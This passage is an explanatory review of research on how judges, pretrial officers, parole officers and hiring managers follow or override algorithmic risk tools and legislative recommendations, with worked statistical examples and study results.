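In a first estimate, using difference-in-differences, release without money bail rose after the reform by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, or about half of their earlier rate of 31%. This agrees with Stevenson's result, because a 15-point rise for 90% of cases would raise the overall rate by 13.5 points. The main weakness is that the data begin less than three months before the reform, so there is little evidence on whether the two groups' release rates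 had been moving in parallel.

Albright's second method compares defendants who scored 13, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high one. After the reform, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. But two things besides the recommendation also changed at the cutoff. The officer described defendants below it as moderate risk and those above it as high risk, and those above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction (about 60%, compared with about 40% below).

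Those two differences existed before the reform as well, when no one got a recommendation. A **difference-in-discontinuities** design therefore subtracts the jump before the reform from the jump after it. If *L* is the effect of the risk label, *F* the effect of the difference in felony records and *R* the effect of the recommendation, then:

jump before = *L* + *F* = 6.5 points

jump after = *L* + *F* + *R* = 12.7 points

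*R* = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives a figure of 50% for defendants just below the cutoff, but in Albright's paper that figure is for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Because the scores are whole numbers, each jump depends partly on the shape of the fitted lines. The design also reduces this problem. If the wrong shape adds two points to the jump both before and after the reform, subtracting one jump from the other removes the error. The error would not cancel if the true shape changed between the two periods. The jump before the reform is also much less precise than the one after it because it comes from so few months. For defendants who scored 13, difference-in-differences gives an increase of 10.1 points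 instead of 6.2, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### What if some judges had not used the risk level before?

The subtraction assumes that the risk label had the same effect in both periods. But officers and judges did not have to discuss the risk level until the new law required it in June 2011. If some judges heard it for the first time as a result, part of the 6.2 points is the effect of the score, not the recommendation.

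Let *u* be the share of cases in which judges used the risk level before the reform. The first jump is then *uL* + *F*, and the subtraction gives:

jump after − jump before = *R* + (1 − *u*)*L*

Albright had no record of the phone calls, so *u* had to come from somewhere else. The boundary between low and moderate risk, at scores of 5 and 6, offers a way to estimate it. The label changes there, but the recommendation doesn't, because both groups got none before the reform and the same one after it. The jump at this boundary was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after. If it was smaller before only because some judges hadn't heard the label, then:

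*u* = 7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 0.80

Judges therefore seem to have used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law required them to. This calculation assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who had not used them would respond to them as the others did.

With *u* at 0.80, the recommendation's effect is 6.2 − 0.2*L*. The data don't reveal *L* exactly, but they limit it. Before the reform, 0.8*L* + *F* was 6.5 points. A felony record should make judges stricter, not more lenient, so *F* can't be below zero and *L* can't exceed 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. The two extremes are:

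- If the label had no effect, *R* is 6.2 points.
- If the label had the largest possible effect, *R* is 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1, or 4.6 points.

The recommendation itself therefore increased release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or about 30–40%, for defendants near the cutoff.

This range covers uncertainty about the label's effect but assumes the 80% figure is exact. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant, so judges may have used the levels in every case, which would put *R* at the full 6.2 points. They may also have used them less often than Albright estimates. The bottom of the range falls to 1.9 points with *u* at 0.6, and to about zero with *u* at 0.5. The conclusion that the recommendation had a large effect of its own therefore depends heavily on the estimate from the other boundary.

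Albright also ran a test that doesn't rely on that estimate. It looked at defendants arrested for misdemeanors (less serious crimes) who had a score of zero, meaning no past convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. Judges don't need a score to see that these defendants, who made up 7% of all cases, are low risk. Yet after the reform, their rate of release without money bail, which had been 66%, rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants. This makes it hard to argue that judges were only responding to new information about risk.

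### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning the blame they expect when a decision goes wrong. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be stricter than their own estimate of the risk justifies.

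In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs and requires money bail if:

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing someone

Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge rates the harm of jailing someone at 2, so the right-hand side is 1. If releasing someone who offends brings blame of 10, the judge requires money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the legislature then recommends release and the blame falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% now go free, although the judge's view of them hasn't changed.

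If recommendations matter only as information about risk, they should have no effect on judges who already know the risk level. If they reduce the blame judges face for lenient choices, release should increase for defendants with a recommendation and stay the same for everyone else. The data fit the second prediction. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13 and hardly changed above that. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

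Some evidence from Virginia suggests that risk scores may make judges more lenient by protecting them from blame. Several judges there told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable releasing someone because it served as a second opinion. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after a man whose crimes featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election. It could explain why sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced a score meant to lengthen them. Leniency towards sex offenders carries an unusually high risk of public anger, so protection from blame would matter more in those cases.

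But neither study measured blame, and other explanations also predict more release for everyone with a recommendation:

- **Obedience.** The recommendation was part of a law. Judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy.
- **Effort.** Requiring money now meant giving a reason. Even a few words may discourage someone who makes many quick decisions by phone.
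- **A new standard.** "Moderate risk" tells a judge how a defendant ranks, but not how likely misconduct is or how much risk is acceptable. The recommendation told judges that the state considered this level low enough for release.

The test on defendants with no risk factors rules out the idea that judges learned something new about those defendants' risk, but all three of these explanations remain possible, because a judge can obey a law, avoid giving a reason or adopt a new standard in an easy case too. A better test would compare judges who face different amounts of blame, such as those close to an election and those who have just won one. If judges follow the recommendation mainly to avoid blame, it should have a larger effect on those close to an election.

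The later decline is also hard to explain by liability alone. Judges had the same excuse from the recommendation in 2016 as in 2011, unless they had learned that it didn't protect them. Their obedience, or their enthusiasm for a new law, could more easily have weakened with time. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show whether the recommendation's own effect lasted.

Some judges followed the recommendation more than others. In another version of the paper, Albright finds that this widened the gap in release without money bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. That can happen even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose the recommendation raises the release rate by 20 percentage points in one county and by 5 in another. If 80% of white defendants but 30% of Black defendants are in the first county, the release rate rises by 17 points for white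 defendants and by 9.5 for Black defendants.

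## Using randomly assigned judges to test whether overrides help

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often overrode the recommendations they saw, but the studies there could not show whether the overrides were good decisions. Randomly assigning judges to cases can help answer that question, because lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed.

### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

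Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. This is the New York City study that simulated a fall in crime, which Virginia's results did not match. They trained a machine learning model to predict pretrial misconduct and compared its choices with those of judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 of those miss court. By jailing ten more people, the stricter judge has prevented three missed court dates. Now suppose the algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. We know which of the 90 missed court, so we can count how many of those ten did. If five did, jailing them would have left 13 missed court dates, compared with the stricter judge's 15, with the same number of people in jail.

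One weakness of the comparison is that the algorithm also gets credit for the lenient judge's decisions to jail ten people, which the judge may have based on something that the files don't mention. The method also can't assess release rates higher than those of the most lenient judges. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how defendants whom even these judges jailed would have behaved if released.

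According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulated fall in crime, with the number of people in jail held constant, was mainly a fall in missed court dates. The algorithm could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. New York's judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every level of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest. Judges also gave a lot of weight to the current charge, releasing risky people who faced minor charges and jailing safer people who faced serious ones.

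A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The model copies a judge's usual habits but not the departures from them, so the departures seem to have done more harm than good. But these judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study gives no direct evidence about what happens when people have an algorithm and can override it.

### Separating skill from leniency

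Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a court where judges did have a tool. Their measure starts with *M*ⱼ, the share of the defendants released by judge *j* who go on to miss court or get arrested again before trial. They then find *s*(*j*), the score cutoff at which the tool would release the same share of defendants as the judge does. If *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the misconduct rate that would follow from applying that cutoff to everyone, then:

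effect of judge *j*'s discretion = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎

A positive number means that the judge did worse than the tool.

Matching the release rates matters because any judge can get a low misconduct rate by jailing a lot of people. Suppose the tool's official cutoff would release 85% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 14%. A strict judge releases 75% and has a misconduct rate of 13%, which looks better. But if we move the cutoff so that the tool also releases 75%, its misconduct rate might fall to 11%, two points lower than the judge's.

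A different judge might agree entirely with the tool's ranking of defendants but prefer to stop at 75%. This judge would also have a rate of 11%, so the effect of discretion would be zero even though the judge overrides the tool in a tenth of cases. Overrides that come only from being stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers therefore don't change the measured effect. The measure reflects the judge's skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones, not whether the judge's release rate is a good one.

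### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Court records contain *M*ⱼ but not *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎, because judges jailed some of the people whom the tool would have released. To fill this gap, we need the average misconduct rate if all defendants at or below the cutoff were released, not a prediction for each jailed person. Random assignment makes that average easier to estimate because it is the same for every judge's defendants. If one judge released all defendants at or below the cutoff, the misconduct rate among them would give us the average.

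Usually no judge does, but some come close. Angelova and colleagues therefore extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, an approach closely related to the one Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. Suppose that 85% of defendants have scores at or below some cutoff, and that three judges treat these low-scoring defendants as follows:

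| | Share of low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 14% |
| Judge B | 90% | 16% |
| Judge C | 95% | 17% |
| Extended line | 100% | 18% |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every five points of release, so the line reaches 18% at full release. That 18% is the tool's estimated misconduct rate if it released 85% of all defendants. A judge who releases the same share but chooses different defendants, and has a misconduct rate of 20%, does two percentage points worse than the tool.

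We can check whether such a line implies a plausible misconduct rate for the people in jail. Out of every 100 low-scoring defendants, Judge A released 80, of whom 11.2 committed misconduct. According to the line, 18 would commit misconduct if all 100 were released, so the 20 whom Judge A jailed would have accounted for the other 6.8, a rate of 34%. That is more than twice the 14% rate among those Judge A released, which is plausible if the judge has some skill in choosing whom to jail.

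### Most judges did worse than the tool

The real court that Angelova and colleagues studied was in a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. It used a points-based tool built on local data, not a modern AI model. The tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

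Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report gave the scores and the recommendation, along with facts the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge.

The tool's recommendations affected judges' decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But judges still overrode about 18% of recommendations. They released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

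| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct compared with the tool at the same release rates | 2.4 points | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Judges who did worse than the tool | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 42% to 97% |

The intervals are simple calculations from the reported standard errors. If judges released people at random, the expected misconduct rate would be the average for all defendants, so judges do worse than random if the people they choose to release are riskier than average. Angelova and colleagues calculate that if judges followed the tool but kept their existing release rates, they would prevent about 300 offences a year.

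The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. The study's more hopeful conclusion, that a skilled person with a tool can beat the tool alone, is based on these judges. But the first interval for judges in the table includes 100%, so the share who beat the tool could be close to zero. The abstract of the later journal article, also called *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, repeats both figures.

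Individual judges are hard to assess because chance affects their results. If a judge releases 83 of 100 people and 16% of those released commit misconduct, the margin of error on that 16% is about eight percentage points either way. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this noise when estimating the shares, and did not try to rank individual judges. But differences between judges seem to last. A judge who looked one point worse than another in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

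The result is compatible with the trial in Dane County, where following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations if its cutoff is in the wrong place. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's recommendations at their official cutoffs, which were harsher than the judge, while Angelova and colleagues move the cutoff until the tool is exactly as lenient as each judge.

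### What the better judges did differently

To compare good judges with bad ones, Angelova and colleagues put judges in the low-skill group if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the tool, and put the rest in the high-skill group. The high-skill group is therefore broader than the top 10% of judges, and the reported averages imply that it handled about a fifth of the cases. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Some of the gap between the groups is probably luck, because the study used the same data to sort the judges and to compare them.

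The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, politics, race, sex and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges and many characteristics to test, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

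The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models' decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, as Kleinberg and colleagues had found for New York's judges as a whole.

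The written reports give some idea of what that information was. Low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to detain people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had other warning signs in the report, even though these did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while low-skill judges put more on race.

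Low-skill judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendants, and another judge had usually made the original decision to release. Across all judges, release rates fell ten points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, so the extra detentions don't appear to have targeted riskier people.

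Some of the measured difference in skill may come from the conditions judges set for release. High-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and nine points more likely to attach conditions about drugs and alcohol, such as treatment. Low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some high-skill judges may be better at helping the people they release without being better at predicting who will offend. The method can't separate these two abilities, because it treats every form of release as the same decision. A court would want to keep such judges in either case, but if their advantage comes from the conditions they set, showing their predictions to other judges would not spread the benefit.

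An unexplained decision may still be a careful one. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the judge, between 2% and 33% of cases did not fit the rules. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these cases, every one involved a mistake in the data, a charge from outside the county that the data left out, or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the data did not include. The judges had reasons for these decisions, but reading the records doesn't test whether the reasons were good.

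### How much depends on the extrapolation

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to defend in Angelova and colleagues' study. The court ran day and night, with a core group of judges working weekdays and others covering nights and weekends, so judges were comparable only if they worked similar shifts. Within shifts, defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ between judges. Adjusting for shifts assumes that a busy Saturday night, for example, affects every judge's release rate in the same way, but the results were similar without the adjustment.

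The extrapolation matters far more. Without it, we could assume that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, or that all of them would have. The share of judges who do worse than the tool is 98% under the first assumption, because every release the tool adds is then safe, and 0% under the second. Any estimate between those two therefore depends on what we infer from the lenient judges' cases.

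Angelova and colleagues tried several alternatives. In one, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best or worst about the people left over. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The method works because at most cutoffs some judge released nearly everyone, so it requires assumptions about only a few people.

A straight line can still mislead if lenient judges are more skilled than strict ones. Suppose the true misconduct rate for a group of defendants is 18%. Strict judges release 80% of them and choose no better than chance, so the misconduct rate among those they release is also 18%. Lenient judges release 90% and choose well, so the rate among those they release is 16%. Extending a line through these points to full release gives 14%, which is four points too low and makes the tool look better than it is. Angelova and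 colleagues report that high-skill judges were spread evenly across release rates. This is reassuring, but they used the same extrapolation to determine which judges were high-skill.

The finding about random release is the more fragile one. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 out of every 100 people arrested. The extrapolated rate for releasing everyone is only 14.7 out of 100, so releasing the other 17 people would have added just 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%. It is hard to believe that the jailed defendants, who had higher risk scores, would have been so much safer than the released ones. But the extrapolated rate has a margin of error of about two points. At the top of that range, the jailed defendants' rate would be about 21%, which would mean the judges did somewhat better than chance.

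The comparison with the tool is more reliable. Judges released 88% of the people whom the tool recommended releasing, and a similar calculation gives a misconduct rate of about 14% among those released. For the tool's average advantage to disappear, the 12% whom judges jailed would need to have been about twice as risky, with a misconduct rate of around 27% if released. In that case, judges who released nearly all low-scoring defendants should have seen clearly more misconduct than judges who jailed more of them, but the fitted line shows no such rise.

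### Judges who want something other than less misconduct

Calling a judge unskilled also assumes that the judge was trying to achieve what the study measures. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants whom the score rated as risky, which would have looked like bad prediction in a study that measured only reoffending. A bail judge might accept more missed hearings to prevent violence, especially before an election, or avoid jailing parents.

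Angelova and colleagues first answer by pointing to the law. Judges may consider punishment and mercy at sentencing, but bail judges in this city could consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, and the court told them so explicitly. A bail judge who pursued other aims would still be failing at the task the law set, though not necessarily for lack of skill.

They also checked whether judges' other aims could explain the results. The results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who was lenient with young people but ranked their risk accurately relative to one another should not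 do worse than the tool within age groups. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse.

A concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. About a third of judges produced a smaller gap than the tool would have between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others had not traded accuracy for fairness.

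These checks deal well with aims that a court file can reveal, but they can't rule out compassion based on something the file leaves out, such as a sick child at home. For such compassion to explain the main result, most of the judges would have to make these exceptions often, in hearings where they rarely asked the defendant anything.

### Why the usual assumption about judges fails

Economists have long used randomly assigned judges for a different purpose, measuring how release or detention affects defendants. The standard method assumes monotonicity, meaning that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. Under this assumption, judges rank defendants the same way and differ only in how many they release. Comparing a stricter judge's cases with a more lenient judge's then shows how release affects the defendants whom only the more lenient judge would release.

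The assumption fails if judges rank people differently, as they must if some are more skilled. Suppose that a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 12 do. The usual calculation divides the change in misconduct by the change in releases:

(12 − 14) ÷ (80 − 70) = −0.2

This should be the misconduct rate of the ten extra people, but a rate can't be negative. The lenient judge released a better-chosen group of 80, not the strict judge's 70 plus ten more.

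The data of Angelova and colleagues show the same pattern. Misconduct rates varied widely among judges with equal release rates, whereas under monotonicity those judges would release the same kinds of people and see the same misconduct. Misconduct also did not rise with leniency, even though monotonicity implies that more lenient judges release riskier people and should see more of it. The Harris County researchers likewise found that judges followed distinct decision processes and that particular judges disagreed on identifiable types of case.

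Extending a line to full release requires less, only that the average relationship between release and misconduct continue up to that point. Individual judges can lie well above or below the line. How a judge ranks defendants no longer matters at full release, because everyone goes free.

### Mistakes that no preference can explain

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, is more cautious about judges' aims and does not assume that they want to minimize misconduct. Rambachan counts a judge's decision as a prediction mistake only if no reasonable set of preferences, combined with any private information, could justify it.

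Without any assumptions, the answer is always yes, because a judge who jails a low-risk person might have heard something alarming in court or might dislike people of that kind. Two restrictions make the question testable. First, the researcher has to name some facts, such as past missed hearings, that may change a judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds that risk. Second, the researcher has to use the random assignment of judges to limit the range of ways jailed defendants could have behaved if released.

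Suppose a judge applies one risk threshold to all defendants of the same race, releasing everyone below it and jailing everyone above it. Any group of released people should then have an average risk below the threshold, and any group of jailed people an average risk above it, whatever the threshold is and however the judge estimates risk. Now suppose this judge releases some defendants who have missed several past hearings, and 45% of them fail to appear again. Suppose also that other judges' cases show that at most 30% of the first-time defendants this judge jails would have failed to appear. No threshold is both above 45% and below 30%, so the judge has ranked these groups wrongly.

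In an earlier draft, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges reacted too little to the difference between predictably very safe and predictably very risky defendants. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the same 20% from the published article.

This is compatible with the 90% in the other city because Rambachan's figure is a minimum. It leaves out every judge whose choices some preference could explain, however badly those choices turned out. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same New York data but pooled all the judges' decisions. As Rambachan points out, their conclusions require judges to share the same preferences and the same quality of private information. Rambachan's newer method examines each judge separately.

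Rambachan also simulated replacing judges who made detectable mistakes with an algorithm, scoring the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detention. When the algorithm decided only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, the results were at least as good as the judges' own under every weighting, and up to 20% better. When it decided all of those judges' cases, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on the weighting. These are worst-case figures, which assume the least favourable behaviour by jailed defendants that the data allow. They suggest that a court could gain by limiting overrides in cases with extreme predicted risk while leaving judges free to decide the rest, where their private information may be worth more.

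### Measuring racial discrimination in an algorithm

The same extrapolation can test an algorithm for discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, define discrimination as recommending release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. The definition covers algorithms that don't use race as an input, because other inputs, such as past arrests, can differ by race among people who would behave the same way.

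Measuring the gap requires only a few averages for each race, which researchers can estimate when judges are randomly assigned. One is the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Another is the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm recommends releasing. For each race, Arnold and colleagues calculated both shares among the defendants each judge released, then extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

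The study used 595,186 New York City cases handled by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013, and a machine learning model similar to that of Kleinberg and colleagues. The model recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the model recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
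| Share of those who would commit misconduct whom the model recommends releasing | 65% | 49% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Among people who would go on to commit misconduct, the model recommended release much more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among people who would not, the gap was roughly two points by a similar calculation, and Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. Averaged over both groups, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

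Human judges in New York also treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently. Arnold and colleagues' 2022 study attributes two-thirds of the gap in actual release rates between the two groups to this disparity. A court choosing between judges and an algorithm should therefore compare the disparity under each.

Equal treatment in this sense can conflict with other kinds of fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when two groups have different rates of misconduct, a model's risk labels generally can't mean the same thing for both groups if its errors are also equally common in both. Most validation studies of risk tools check only whether a label means the same thing for everyone, so a tool can pass and still have a gap like New York's.

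Arnold and colleagues found that using only released defendants, with no extrapolation, would have made the gap 1.2 points smaller, so selective labels mattered less than one might fear. However, extrapolation can't correct the outcome data. Misconduct includes new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. If police are more likely to arrest a Black defendant than a white defendant for the same behaviour, some defendants the study treats as equally risky are not, and the true gap is probably larger than 7.9 points.

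## Why people override, and when they follow a bad recommendation

Comparing randomly assigned judges can show whether overrides help, but not why people make them. The override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to either question. People may override a tool because they estimated the risk better or worse than it did, because they have a different aim, or because they fear blame.

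### What an override rate mixes together

Suppose two child-protection offices each handle 1,000 calls with the same tool, and the tool's recommendation is wrong in 200 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 150 | 50 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 300 |

Following the tool every time would have produced 200 wrong decisions. Staff in Office A reduce that number to 100 and staff in Office B increase it to 300, even though both offices have the same override rate. Real offices can't fill in the first two rows, because nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite decision.

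Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because much of it can be coincidence. The judge in Dane County matched the tool's recommendations almost as often when they were hidden as when they were shown.

Staff can also override a tool without leaving a record. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them court staff, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, pretrial officers calculate a risk score before the judge sees the case, and the state tells them not to override more than 15% of recommendations. One officer described changing the answers about employment and drug history when a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change. Officers can also keep the recommendation and write the judge a note arguing against it.

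This affects the judges' figures too. If an officer changes an answer so that the tool recommends detention, and the judge then detains the defendant, the judge is recorded as following the tool. Some of the variation in officers' answers is unintentional. For example, two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

### Do people override because they know more?

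If people override a tool only when they have useful information that it lacks, those who override more should get better results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested this at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore the rating.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. Suppose three applicants rated green and two with the lower rating of yellow apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, so the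 exception rate is 33%. Without this division, the measure would depend heavily on who happened to apply.

The average rate was 22%, across 445 managers and about 3,700 pools of applicants. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher made hires who stayed 6–7% less time than other managers' hires at the same location. The companies cared about how long hires stayed because half left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

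Locations adopted the test at different times, which let Hoffman and colleagues estimate its effect. They estimate that it lengthened the average hire's stay by about 26% at a location with a typical exception rate. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their results imply a gain of only about 9%.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns down a job and the manager then hires a yellow, the data show an exception the manager didn't choose to make. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12–14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be chance. Many of the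 exceptions, especially the most extreme ones, therefore look like mistakes.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern among judges. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed the tool released over three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet recidivism did not differ between the two groups' defendants. If the stricter judges had been good at spotting danger that the tool missed, we would expect less crime among their defendants. But the area a judge represented helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, so the two groups may have had different kinds of defendants.

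Parole officers in Georgia may have made better use of their discretion. The state's tool scores each person leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 with scores next to one of these boundaries. Officers overrode the recommendation with stricter supervision for 1,254 of them and with lighter supervision for 941.

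After adjusting for recorded differences, Assamidanov and Powell found that people under stricter supervision were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years. Lighter supervision made no significant difference. They conclude that officers could tell who needed closer supervision and who could safely have less.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study describes the assignment of officers as random, but its main estimates compare people whose recommendation an officer overrode with people whose recommendation stood, and officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people for strict supervision, so the true benefit should be even larger than estimated. But their data are also consistent with officers having picked less risky people. Those who got stricter supervision had more violent convictions,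 but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drugs, property crime and felonies overall, so they might have been arrested less often even without it.

### When the decision-maker has other aims

People sometimes override a tool for a goal it wasn't built to serve, and this can look like a bad prediction. One officer told Riley that a homeless daily heroin user with no friends or family would, if released, end up "right back here or dead". The tool predicts missed hearings and new arrests, not overdoses, so jailing someone for their own protection isn't a mistake about the risk of arrest, though it may still be wrong.

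Judges may care about how bad a crime would be as well as how likely it is. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched some of their hearings. One judge detained a low-scoring defendant charged with battery in a case involving a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The same judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. A tool that treats every new arrest alike can't distinguish a possible shooting from a possible drug arrest. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to the seriousness of the charge and to criminal history.

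Researchers can separate other aims from bad judgement by measuring whether the people who override do better on another outcome. In the hiring study, managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had records of output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found that managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 1% for each standard deviation in the exception rate. This check works only when someone has recorded the relevant outcome, and a court file would not show whether jail prevented an overdose.

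### Blame before an election

The Kentucky study did not test whether the risk of blame affects judges' decisions. An election can make this test possible, because it changes how much blame a judge risks but not the facts of each case.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017, and the paper uses difference-in-differences to compare their decisions in each quarter with those of the other 38. Just before the election, the 17 judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

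Over the whole period, judges overrode the tool and released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining. Their private information and their trust in the tool are unlikely to have changed for a few months and then changed back. Fear of blame fits the timing much better, since voters can easily condemn a judge who released someone against a tool's advice. But judges facing voters might have become harsher towards risky defendants even without a tool, and the study has no comparison court to rule that out.

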